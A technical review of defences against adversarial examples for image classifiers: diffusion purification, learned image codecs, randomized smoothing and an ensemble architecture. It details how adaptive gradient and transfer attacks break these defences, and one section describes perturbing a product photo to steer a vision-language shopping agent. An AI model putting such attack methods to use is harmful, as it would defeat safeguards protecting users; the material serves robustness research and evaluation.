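Most of the transformations of 2017 and 2018 were simple, and the early purifiers relied on image generators that were poor by later standards. Diffusion models produce far more convincing images, so they were a natural choice for restoring attacked images. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, a purifier built on such a model, which was more robust in its tests than the best adversarially trained classifiers. Attacks with better gradients later lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from over 70% to about 46%, well below that of the best adversarially trained models, though most of the earlier transformations had fallen to zero.

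### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model has a forward process, which gradually buries an image x under random noise. At time t, which runs from 0 to 1, the result is

x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · noise.

The function α(t) starts at 1 and falls almost to 0, so x(0) is the original image and x(1) is nearly pure noise. The noise is drawn independently for each pixel value and has a standard deviation of 1.

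The reverse process turns noise back into an image. Developers add known noise to ordinary images and train a network to predict it from x(t) and t. The model can then start from pure noise and work back to t = 0 in many small steps. Each step removes a little of the predicted noise and, in the standard version, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, so two runs from the same starting point end in different images.

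DiffPure adds noise to the attacked image up to a stopping time t*, runs the reverse process back to time 0, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

This might work because the added noise is much larger than the attacker's change. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) divides the forward process into 1,000 steps, with the noise variance per step rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. After 100 steps, the image has been scaled by √α = 0.947 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.321. Diffusion models usually store brightness on a scale from −1 to 1, where an attacker's change of 8/255 is 0.063. The forward process shrinks this to 0.059, less than a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. Nie and colleagues proved that the forward process always brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones, as measured by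 the KL divergence.

But the clean and attacked images may still be far apart after noise is added. The noise hides the change in any single pixel value, but small changes to 3,072 values add up, as they do in a linear classifier. Along the direction of the attack, the two noisy images differ by 3.3, about ten times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. Someone who had both originals could almost always tell which one a noisy image came from. Reducing the difference to one standard deviation takes about 500 steps. By then the image has only 28% of its original contrast, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.96, and the reverse process may well produce a convincing picture of something else.

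The stopping time therefore trades removed perturbation against lost content. Lee and Kim varied it between 30 and 300 steps and found that clean accuracy fell throughout, while robust accuracy at first rose. Nie and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the purified image can be from the clean one. With high probability,

‖purified − clean‖ ≤ ‖perturbation‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C + γ · S.

Here γ grows with the stopping time, C depends on the number of pixel values and the chosen confidence, and S limits the size of the network's corrections. The last two terms come from adding noise and removing it again. The bound is lowest when t* is zero and DiffPure does nothing, so it gives a reason to stop early but does not prove that purification removes any of the perturbation. The bound is also loose. For a CIFAR-10 image after 100 steps, at 95% confidence, the second term alone is about 27,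 while the attacker's perturbation has length 3.5.

### One purifier for every classifier and attack

Like other purifiers, DiffPure leaves the classifier unchanged, so one diffusion model could protect any classifier for similar images. The diffusion model's training doesn't target a particular attack, so DiffPure might also work against unforeseen ones.

The original results seemed to support this. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, DiffPure's published robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.29% with a WideResNet-70-16 classifier. Nie and colleagues reported gains over adversarial training of up to 5.44 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 points on ImageNet. The gain reached 36 points against attacks that the adversarially trained models had not seen in training.

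### Gradients through a long random process

An attacker with full knowledge of DiffPure has to carry the gradient back through the classifier and then through every denoising step. Ordinary back-propagation stores the network's internal results for every step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps and soon exceeds what a graphics card has. Earlier diffusion purifiers were mostly tested with BPDA, which avoids this problem by replacing the purifier's gradient with an approximation.

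Nie and colleagues recognised that this test was too weak and used the adjoint method instead. It treats the reverse process as a differential equation with random noise and computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards along the same path, using the same amount of memory however many steps there are. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on how closely a numerical solver retraces the path. An attacker who follows a wrong gradient makes the defence look stronger than it is.

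A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, longer steps. Lee and Kim used this to compute gradients by ordinary back-propagation through a shortened process, then tested the resulting images on the full-length DiffPure. They used PGD with EOT, which averages gradients over several random runs. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from the shortened process.

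The gap was as large for other purifiers. This table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under BPDA and under the stronger of two attacks with direct gradients:

| Defence | BPDA | Direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP, which steers the output towards the input | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP, an earlier relative of diffusion purifiers | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO, which uses no diffusion | 47.18% | 0.00% |

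The approximation BPDA uses can explain why it failed here after breaking image quilting and JPEG. In its simplest form, BPDA assumes that the purifier's output is nearly the same as its input. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the corresponding assumption about purifiers, that they bring attacked images close to clean ones. When a purifier combines information from many pixels, the approximation can give the attacker a useless direction. Suppose that a purifier replaces two pixel values with their average, and that the classifier's score is twice the first value minus the second. To reduce the score, BPDA lowers the first value and raises the second by the same amount, which leaves their average and therefore the score unchanged. The true gradient is 0.5 for both values, so an attacker who uses it lowers both.

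AutoAttack was also weaker than plain PGD with EOT. Even with the better gradients, it left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy, nearly 17 points higher than under PGD with EOT. This result supports RobustBench's rule against models that make random choices. Under ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, the choice of attack mattered much less, with accuracy at 81.70% under AutoAttack and 79.45% under PGD with EOT.

The adjoint method also overstated the robustness of SODEF, the differential-equation defence whose gain on RobustBench disappeared under transferred attacks. In Lee and Kim's tests, SODEF seemed to raise its classifier's robust accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76% when attacks used adjoint gradients, but lowered it to 49.28% when they used direct gradients.

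The shortened process is itself an approximation, so stronger attacks are possible. *ADBM* (2024) presents an attack that lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy to 45.83%, compared with 51.13% under Lee and Kim's method and the original 71.29%. These three figures seem to be for the larger WideResNet-70-16, so they are not directly comparable with the 46.84% above. An attacker can now compute full gradients by storing a few intermediate results and recomputing the rest when needed, which saves memory but takes longer.

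### Random answers and repeated attempts

*DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of standard attacks on diffusion purifiers to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory limits and randomness. Its attack also uses the partly denoised images, pushing them away from the images at the same noise level in the forward process. This gives the attacker a useful signal at many denoising steps, so the attack relies less on a gradient that has passed through all of them.

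Randomness also makes it unclear what counts as a correct answer. Suppose a purified image gets the right label in 90% of runs. A single-run test will usually count it as robust, and a majority vote over 11 runs almost always will. But an attacker who can submit the same image ten times and needs to succeed only once will do so about 65% of the time.

Two later attacks handle the randomness differently. DiffHammer (2024) uses several purification runs but replaces EOT's plain average with a procedure based on expectation–maximisation, which alternates between weighting the runs and improving the attack. DiffBreak (2025) evaluates purifiers by a majority vote over several purified copies. It limits the perturbation by LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference, instead of ℓ∞, so its results are hard to compare with the others. How much either attack adds depends on the test, and in a 2026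 comparison both did worse than a much simpler attack.

### Attacks that carry over between purifiers

That comparison comes from Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They asked whether an attacker who knows the classifier but not the purifier can build adversarial examples on a different purifier. Their attack, PGDTransfer, is PGD with EOT through a short diffusion purifier with three denoising steps. They tested 500 ImageNet-style photographs that every system classified correctly before the attack, with a budget of 4/255. The table shows how often each attack succeeded:

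| Attack | JPEG | DiffPure | SSNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the bare classifier | 19.4% | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| BPDA with EOT | 54.2% | 15.8% | 64.0% |
| DiffHammer | 65.8% | 47.2% | 73.2% |
| DiffBreak | 63.6% | 53.0% | 63.4% |
| DiffAttack | 78.4% | 60.0% | 87.0% |
| PGDTransfer | 82.2% | 63.6% | 91.2% |

SSNI is a newer diffusion purifier that chooses the amount of noise separately for each image. PGDTransfer succeeded 79.5% of the time on average across all eight purifiers. (The published average of 80.4% includes a classifier with no purifier.) A defender therefore gains little by keeping the choice of purifier secret, at least when the attacker knows the classifier. The shared classifier does not fully explain the high success rate, because attacks built through a simple averaging filter succeeded against DiffPure only 7.4% of the time.

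Wang and colleagues also studied what purifiers do to an image by adding random patterns of ±16/255, purifying the results several times, and recording how each output value responded. If purification restored the original, most values would have stayed the same whatever the pattern, but few did. Many moved in a consistent direction for every pattern, which suggests that purifiers smooth an image into a new one and rarely undo the perturbation. The evidence is limited because random patterns are not adversarial and a value can differ from the original without affecting the classifier.

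The same maps help explain when BPDA fails. Averaging filters and JPEG leave a clean image nearly unchanged, so treating them as if they did nothing is a fair approximation. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images. BPDA's success rates of 54.2% on JPEG and 15.8% on DiffPure fit this account, but its 64.0% on SSNI does not, unless SSNI often adds so little noise that it also barely changes the image.

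### Using more noise

If noise is what weakens the attack, a purifier that could add more of it without losing the image should be more robust. Nguyen and colleagues designed NADD to add much more noise than DiffPure, then combine each denoising step with a step towards a target near the input. This target is the input plus a random offset of limited length. The upper limit should keep the output close enough to the input to preserve its content, while the lower limit should stop it from copying the perturbation. The pull towards the target weakens as the noise falls and stops before denoising ends.

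The early stop was essential. When Nguyen and colleagues let the pull continue to the end, robust accuracy was close to zero, because the purifier rebuilt the perturbation along with the image. GDMP also steers towards the input, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute its poor result in Lee and Kim's tests to the same problem.

On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 and a budget of 8/255, NADD reached 59.52% accuracy under PGD with EOT, while Lee and Kim's improved purifier, which repeats purification eight times, reached 55.82%. The attack on NADD used 200 iterations with 20 random runs each, or 4,000 passes through the purifier per image, which is why such tests usually cover only about 500 images. With 512 images, sampling error alone is about two points for each figure, so NADD's lead could be due to chance.

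NADD scored 44.23% on ImageNet at 4/255, which Nguyen and colleagues call a record for both purification and adversarial training. But they measured it with AutoAttack, which was weaker against NADD on CIFAR-10 than PGD with EOT (71.09% accuracy versus 59.52%). Their comparison also omits newer adversarially trained models on RobustBench that score above 55% at the same budget. They leave attacks designed around NADD's correction step to future work, and such attacks may push its CIFAR-10 accuracy below 59.52%.

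### Purifying the pages that agents see

Purification may seem more attractive for an agent built on a large vision-language model, which reads both images and text, because retraining one is expensive. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested purifiers in front of a web-shopping agent built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent has to pick a named product from five photographs. The attacker alters the photograph of one wrong product, changing each pixel value by up to 64/255, to make the agent choose that product. Changes this large are visible, but people could still recognise the products.

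The first difficulty was resolution, because diffusion models work at a fixed size, often 256 by 256 pixels, and existing purifiers shrink the input to fit. On a separate task in which the model answers questions about text in photographs, shrinking the image and purifying it lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points. Cutting the image into overlapping tiles and purifying each at full resolution lowered it by 4.0 points. The claim that one purifier works for any classifier therefore holds only if the purifier preserves the details each model needs.

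Lin and colleagues then compared an attacker who knew the agent's model but not the defence with an adaptive attacker who optimised the perturbation through the defence. The table gives the agent's accuracy on the attacked pages:

| Defence | Pages | Attacker unaware of the defence | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 16/255 | 60 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
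| Diffusion, fixed noise level 0.2 | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same with more noise | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| SSNI | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% |

Divide-and-Conquer, a diffusion purifier, adds extra noise where the model's attention is concentrated. It and JPEG at quality 60 both reduce clean accuracy by 3.0 points, so the comparison is fair, and Divide-and-Conquer is clearly more robust. With JPEG, the agent's accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3%, or from 24 correct pages to 5. With SSNI, the agent chose correctly on only three fewer pages out of 20, and the 95% interval for its final accuracy runs from 10% to 50%.

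The accuracy figures for diffusion purifiers are probably too high. When Lin and colleagues extended the attack on 20 pages from 60 to 180 iterations and added a restart, accuracy fell by another 15 points for the fixed noise level and by 2.5 points for the basic form of Divide-and-Conquer. They did not report this check for the version with more noise, which has the best result in the table, so that result is among the least tested.

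The more elaborate ways of placing the noise added little. Removing Divide-and-Conquer's attention mask made no clear difference to its robustness. SSNI, which estimates how much noise each input needs, did 18.3 points worse against the unaware attacker than a constant noise level with the same clean accuracy. A smooth, blurry perturbation looks like ordinary image content, so SSNI's estimate barely rose on attacked photographs. Its average noise level on the attacked pages was only 0.048, which supports the suggestion that BPDA works on SSNI because SSNI often changes little.

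### Turning noise into a guarantee

All of these accuracies could fall again under a better attack. Randomized smoothing also adds noise, but in a way that allows a proof. The defender classifies many copies of an image, each with fresh noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common answer. If the classifier gives that answer with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then no ℓ2 change smaller than

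R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations, below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, it is 2.33, so the radius R is 0.58.

The worst case for the defender is a classifier whose right and wrong answers lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the right side, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations from the image. An attacker who moves the image 0.5 towards the boundary brings it two standard deviations closer. That leaves 0.33, so about 63% of the noisy copies still fall on the right side and the right answer wins the vote. A move of 0.6 brings the image 2.4 standard deviations closer, and the share drops to about 47%. The same move does no more damage if the boundary has any other shape. The proof uses only p from the classifier, so gradient masking cannot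 affect it.

The defender has to estimate p from noisy copies of the image and allow for sampling error. If all of 100,000 copies get the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% sure that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95 for σ = 0.25. Adding more noise could extend the radius, but only if the classifier still recognises the images.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so denoised smoothing puts a denoiser in front of one and treats the two together as the classifier in the proof. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. They first find the time t at which the forward process has added the right proportion of noise. For example, σ = 0.25 becomes 0.5 when pixels are scaled from −1 to 1. This requires α = 0.8, which Lee and Kim's schedule reaches after about 145 steps.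 The model then removes the noise in a single step, which makes it practical to classify thousands of noisy copies. DiffPure is similar, but the guarantee does not apply to it because it takes many denoising steps and has no certified vote.

With this method, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5. Unlike the robust accuracies above, that figure is a lower bound, but it concerns a much weaker attacker than the usual ℓ∞ one. On CIFAR-10, changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 change of 1.74, three times the radius of 0.58, so that radius protects against ℓ∞ changes of only about 2.7/255. Covering the full 8/255 with p = 0.99 would take noise with a standard deviation of 0.75, three quarters of the brightness range, which would hide most of a small photograph's content. The mismatch grows with image size, and at 224 by 224 pixels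 an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers an ℓ∞ change of about a third of one brightness level.

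## Realistic image compression compared with adversarial training

Diffusion purifiers are slow and give random outputs, which makes them hard to attack even when they add little robustness. An image codec, which compresses and rebuilds a picture, can do a similar job in one quick pass with no randomness. The JPEG codec had failed as a defence by 2018, but newer codecs based on neural networks can fill in lost detail so realistically that the result looks like an untouched photograph. In *Keep It Real*, Räber and colleagues tested whether this realism protects a classifier. Under a short attack, a codec called CRDR seemed about as robust on ImageNet as adversarially trained classifiers from 2019 and 2020. A longer attack nearly halved its robust accuracy, leaving it far behind current adversarially trained models.

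### Learned compression and realism

A learned codec consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns the image into a smaller set of rounded numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. Developers train both networks to minimise

L = rate + λ · distortion − β · realism.

The rate is the number of bits needed to store the image. Distortion is the average distance between each original and its reconstruction. Realism is the negative of a divergence, such as the KL divergence, between the distribution of reconstructions and that of natural images, so its maximum is zero, when the two distributions match. A codec could have perfect realism but very high distortion if it reconstructed every photograph as a sharp picture of something else. The weights λ and β set the balance between these terms. A defender doesn't need to store the compressed file, so the rate matters mainly because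 a codec trained to save bits learns to discard detail.

Minimising distortion can make an image less realistic. Suppose the stored numbers encode that a patch contains leaves but not where each leaf is, so every pixel is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The decoder minimises its average squared error, at 0.09, by setting every pixel to 0.5, but this makes the patch a uniform grey. A decoder that picks 0.2 or 0.8 at random produces something closer to leaf texture, but it is off by 0.6 half of the time, which doubles the average squared error to 0.18.

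Realism might help a classifier in two ways. A realistic decoder avoids blurs and compression artefacts, which rarely occur in classifiers' training images and which they handle badly. The detail it generates also replaces the fine texture in which an attacker would hide a perturbation. But that detail depends on the encoded image, so an attacker can still influence it, much as they could influence which patches image quilting used. When Räber and colleagues attacked CRDR at high realism, the perturbations followed the edges of objects and could alter the generated textures.

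### Six codecs under attack

Each of six codecs was placed in front of an ordinary ResNet-50, and all except MRIC were also placed in front of an ordinary vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Three of the codecs, JPEG, Hyperprior and ELIC, aim only for low distortion. HiFiC is related to Hyperprior but produces more realistic images. MRIC and CRDR have an adjustable β that lets the same network run at low or high realism, so they give the cleanest test of the effect of realism.

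The first attack was PGD on the classifier alone, by an attacker who did not know about the codec. The second was white-box PGD, with gradients taken through both the codec and the classifier. The third and fourth used BPDA, one with the identity function as the codec's substitute and the other with a network trained to imitate the codec. The fifth ignored the classifier and searched for the change that made the codec's output differ most from its input. The sixth, for adjustable codecs only, computed gradients at a different realism setting from the defender's.

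White-box PGD took ten steps, and the attack with the trained substitute took 100. This table shows ResNet-50's accuracy under the first five attacks at 4/255:

| Codec | No attack | Unaware attacker | White-box PGD | BPDA, identity | BPDA, trained substitute | Attack on the codec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 65.68% | 8.72% | 18.70% | 5.19% | 68.67% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% | 78.82% |
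| ELIC | 60.03% | 58.79% | 16.43% | 40.00% | 17.98% | 54.48% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 59.52% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% | 59.20% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 16.30% | 39.36% | 28.96% | 41.28% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% | 55.67% |

Hyperprior looks invulnerable to white-box PGD, but the attacker who did not know about it lowered its accuracy to 48.76%, a clear sign of gradient masking. With the trained substitute, accuracy fell to 0.98%. Running white-box PGD for longer would not have exposed the problem, because accuracy was still 78.92% after 400 steps. When Räber and colleagues replaced the codec's gradient with random noise, accuracy was 79.22%, so the real gradient was no more useful than noise. Hyperprior probably leaves most of the perturbation in place, since it barely affects clean accuracy, which is 80.64% without any codec.

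Repeated compression also looked more robust than it was. The same four researchers had earlier claimed that compressing an image many times strengthens the defence. In the new tests, ResNet-50 with 50 rounds of JPEG compression had 67.92% accuracy at 8/255 when the attacker computed gradients through all 50 rounds. When the attacker computed them through a single round and used the resulting images against all 50, accuracy was 7.10%.

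### How much realism adds

Raising CRDR's realism increased robust accuracy at 4/255 from 16.30% to 34.50%, measured against the strongest of the six attacks in each case. MRIC's robust accuracy rose from 26.68% to 39.00%, though it was tested against fewer attacks. With the vision transformer as the classifier, CRDR's rose from 14.44% to 27.28%.

Some of CRDR's gain comes from clearer pictures, because higher realism also raised clean accuracy from 46.02% to 61.72%. At low realism, the classifier kept 35% of its clean accuracy under attack. Keeping the same share at high realism would have given about 22% accuracy under attack, so roughly 6 points of the 18-point gain come from better recognition of clean images and the other 12 from greater resistance to attack.

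When codecs differ in design, the more realistic one is not always more robust. HiFiC was built for realism and has almost the same clean accuracy as CRDR at high realism, but it kept only 11.83% accuracy under attack, less than ELIC and less than CRDR at low realism. The way a codec discards detail evidently matters too. HiFiC beat Hyperprior, but Hyperprior changes its input so little that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism either.

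Räber and colleagues argue that realism does not work by masking gradients. They found that the loss around successfully attacked images had a standard deviation of 0.33 for CRDR at low realism and 0.32 at high realism. Both are about six times the bare classifier's 0.05, so CRDR's loss surface is rough at either setting. However, their sixth attack suggests that realism adds a little masking. At 8/255, the most effective gradients against low-realism CRDR were those computed at its own setting. Against high-realism CRDR, gradients computed with β an eighth as large worked better than its own, leaving 21.18% accuracy rather than 24.32%.

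### Ten steps or 400

On a rough loss surface, a gradient is a reliable guide only over short distances, so ten steps may be too few to find a good attack. Running white-box PGD for longer on 5,000 images gave these accuracies for ResNet-50 with CRDR:

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 10.86% |
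| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 8.86% |
| 200 | 7.70% | 19.94% | 7.46% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 6.46% |

Realism still helps after 400 attack steps, with 19.22% accuracy compared with 7.68% without it. Accuracy at 4/255 has nearly stopped falling, but a stronger attack might lower it further. The default step size was a quarter of the budget, which is coarse for a long attack, and Auto-PGD would have shortened it when progress stalled. All six attacks use gradients, although the gradient-free Square Attack has exposed masked gradients in other defences. Räber and colleagues acknowledge that CRDR still has some gradient masking that standard PGD does not fully overcome.

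Extra steps make much less difference to at least some adversarially trained models. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), a ViT-B had 37.96% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 4/255, 37.52% under 100 steps, and 34.62% under AutoAttack. Ten-step PGD can still overstate the robustness of an adversarially trained model. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports 52.22% accuracy under that test for the transformer XCiT-L12, but 43.78% in its main evaluation, which used AutoAttack. Training the model on two-step attacks raised its accuracy in the main evaluation to 47.60%.

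### Old and new adversarially trained models

Räber and colleagues compared CRDR at 4/255 with two diffusion purifiers and two adversarially trained networks. Engstrom and colleagues released one of the networks in 2019, and the other is the one-step model by Wong and colleagues from 2020. The figures for all four rivals come from Lee and Kim, who also tested a stronger adversarially trained network by Salman and colleagues that the comparison left out. The table restores it, uses Lee and Kim's own clean accuracies and adds the longer attack on CRDR:

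| Defence of a ResNet-50 | PGD steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Salman and colleagues | 20 | 63.86% | 39.11% |
| Adversarial training, Engstrom and colleagues | 20 | 62.42% | 33.20% |
| Adversarial training, Wong and colleagues | 20 | 53.83% | 28.04% |
| DiffPure | 20 | 71.48% | 38.71% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 20 | 70.74% | 42.15% |
| CRDR, high realism | 10 | 61.72% | 35.88% |
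| CRDR, high realism | 400 | 62.02% | 19.22% |

Only CRDR was attacked with ten steps, although Räber and colleagues present the whole comparison as a ten-step test. Lee and Kim attacked the other models with 20 steps, and for the purifiers they also averaged each gradient over 20 random runs. CRDR therefore outscored two of the adversarially trained networks on an easier test. After 400 steps, CRDR's accuracy is nearly 9 points below even the one-step model's accuracy after 20. The purifiers' figures are also doubtful, because 20 steps is a short attack on a long random process.

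The adversarially trained ViT-B, a vision transformer, had 69.10% clean accuracy and 37.96% accuracy under 20 PGD steps. An ordinary ViT-B with CRDR compression applied to its inputs had 68.82% clean accuracy and 28.28% under 10 steps. The adversarially trained model was about 10 points more accurate under attack at nearly the same clean accuracy, even though it faced the longer attack.

Current models are much stronger than those in the original comparison. According to Bunzel, the top ImageNet model on RobustBench at 4/255 has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% under AutoAttack, and the average robust accuracy of all 30 models, including the oldest, is 46.69%. The top model uses the MeanSparse filter, whose apparent gains on CIFAR-10 disappeared under an adaptive attack, so its true robust accuracy may be a few points lower. That would not change the comparison with CRDR. In Räber and colleagues'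 PGD tests, nine recent models without the filter had 58.00% to 70.66% accuracy at 4/255. These models use larger or newer networks than ResNet-50, so the gap is not due to adversarial training alone.

### Running time

CRDR is much faster than diffusion purifiers. On one consumer graphics card, ResNet-50 takes 0.5 seconds to classify 100 images, and CRDR adds 1.5 seconds, making the total time four times as long. Lee and Kim's purifier takes more than 60 minutes, over 7,200 times as long as the classifier. Adversarial training requires extra computation before deployment but does not slow classification.

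A fast defence is also easier to test. Räber and colleagues used about 2,000 GPU-hours trying to attack a diffusion purifier with a trained substitute, the method that had broken Hyperprior, but found no useful gradients. They then ran PGD through a simplified version of the purifier with nine denoising steps. Attacking 64 images this way took two days on two data-centre GPUs.

After 100 steps at 8/255, the purified classifier's accuracy was about 20% after adjusting for its mistakes on clean images, compared with 8.86% for CRDR under the same number of steps. Counting an image as broken if any step of the attack fooled the classifier lowers the purifier's figure to about 10%. With so few images, these results can't establish which defence is more robust, but they do show that Lee and Kim's 42.15% at 4/255 is a poor guide to how the purifier would perform against a larger budget and a longer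 attack.

### Adding a codec to a robust classifier

Combining a purifier with adversarial training gave less protection than adversarial training alone when Räber and colleagues put CRDR, set to high quality and high realism, in front of 11 leading RobustBench models. Accuracy fell for every model at every budget tested. On average, clean accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.0%, accuracy at 4/255 from 61.6% to 56.5%, and accuracy at 8/255 from 42.9% to 36.3%. The true loss may be larger, because any gradient masking from the codec would make the combination look more robust than it is.

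Lee and Kim had seen the same effect with a diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, a robust classifier by Gowal and colleagues had 69.03% accuracy alone, 58.24% after purification with 100 steps of noise, and 52.97% with 200. A TRADES classifier's accuracy fell from 55.32% alone to 54.02% with 100 steps and 51.52% with 200. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure improved adversarially trained classifiers, but their evaluation used the weaker adjoint gradients.

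Other kinds of test-time defence have done no better. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-examined nine defences that adjust the input or the model for each new image, usually by running an optimisation. Five used a classifier that was already robust. Four of these lowered the classifier's robust accuracy by 1.0 to 5.5 points, and the fifth left it at 66.6%, although its designers had claimed 79.2%. An attack that used only the predicted labels, and so could not be misled by gradients, was enough to show that the claimed figure was too high. The other four defences started from classifiers with between 0% and 7.7% robust accuracy and raised it to between 3.7% and 33.7%. The nine defences made classification take between 2 and 518 times as long.

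SODEF, the defence based on a differential equation, seemed more robust than it was because of an easily overlooked testing error. Its original evaluation used AutoAttack to build adversarial examples against the underlying classifier, then tested the full system on them. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, which it often does against a robust classifier, so most of the "attacked" images were clean. Croce and colleagues instead used Auto-PGD to maximise the loss on every image, whether or not the result fooled the classifier. SODEF's accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%, below the 53.9% of the classifier alone.

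These defences can help a weak classifier but tend to harm a robust one. Räber and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the harm, though they tested neither. Compression may discard the features that a robust classifier relies on, or adversarial training may have fitted the classifier too closely to clean images and PGD perturbations, so that it handles compressed images badly. The codec's own errors may also add to the attacker's change and push some images past what the classifier can withstand. An ordinary classifier has much more to gain because it depends heavily on fragile details that the codec replaces.

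No combination of a purifier and an adversarially trained classifier published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have survived an adaptive attack. Newer purifiers are also still tested in ways that favour them. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that PGD with EOT is the stronger test of diffusion purifiers, but uses AutoAttack with full gradients to compare its purifier with adversarial training.

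## Ensemble Everything Everywhere: an architecture change that was re-evaluated

Unlike purifiers and codecs, which leave the classifier unchanged, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) changes its architecture. The paper reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, close to RobustBench's record of 73.71%. An adaptive attack later lowered the robust accuracy of a model of this design from 61.8% to 11.3%. Other architecture changes have also proved much less robust than first reported, except those with a proof of robustness and those combined with adversarial training.

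### Four versions of one image

The defended classifier takes four versions of each image as a single input. It shrinks a 32×32 photograph to 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels, enlarges each copy back to full size, and stacks the copies with the original, giving 12 colour channels instead of three. Each version also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes of contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the human eye, which constantly makes tiny movements and sees less detail away from the centre of its view. They built the classifier by replacing the first and last layers of a ResNet152 pretrained on ImageNet, then training it on the stacked images for a few epochs.

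The coarse copies limit what an attacker can do. Each pixel of the 4×4 copy is roughly the average of 64 original pixels. If the attacker moves each of those 64 values up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the changes cancel and the average moves by only about 1/255. A change reaches the coarse copy at full strength only if it has the same sign across the whole block. To fool every copy, the perturbation therefore needs broad patches of light and colour as well as fine texture.

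All of this happens to the input at test time, so the first part of the defence is an input transformation. The next two parts change the architecture.

### Classifiers on the intermediate layers

A deep network computes its answer in stages, and normally only the last stage produces a classification. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a simple linear classifier to each intermediate layer and trained these classifiers without changing the network. When they attacked the final answer, the intermediate classifiers mostly still gave the right class, and the probability of the attacker's class rose only in the last few layers. Attacks on early layers likewise had little effect on the later ones. They concluded that combining the layers' predictions could counteract an attack, and they called this combination a self-ensemble.

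The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because each attack targeted a single layer. The results show that a perturbation built for one layer seldom fools the others, but they leave open whether a perturbation within the budget could fool many layers together. An attacker who knows about the vote would look for such a perturbation.

### How CrossMax combines the layers

Averaging the layers' scores would let one very confident layer decide the outcome. CrossMax, the rule that Fort and Lakshminarayanan use instead, borrows from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so that a single extreme bid has limited effect. It has three steps:

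1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median across layers, and choose the class with the highest result.

When the predictors are layers of one network, which differ in quality, the third step takes the third-highest score instead of the median. The median is easier to follow with three layers. Suppose that an attacker has altered a picture of a cat and fooled the last layer into seeing a car:

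| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Middle layer | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Last layer | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Average | 3.67 | 2.00 | 4.67 |

The average picks the car. CrossMax first subtracts 4, 5 and 12 from the three rows:

| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Middle layer | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Last layer | −10 | −9 | 0 |

The highest values in the columns are now 0, −2 and 0, so the second step changes only the dog column, which becomes 0, −2 and −7. The medians are 0 for cat, −2 for dog and −3 for car, so the prediction is cat.

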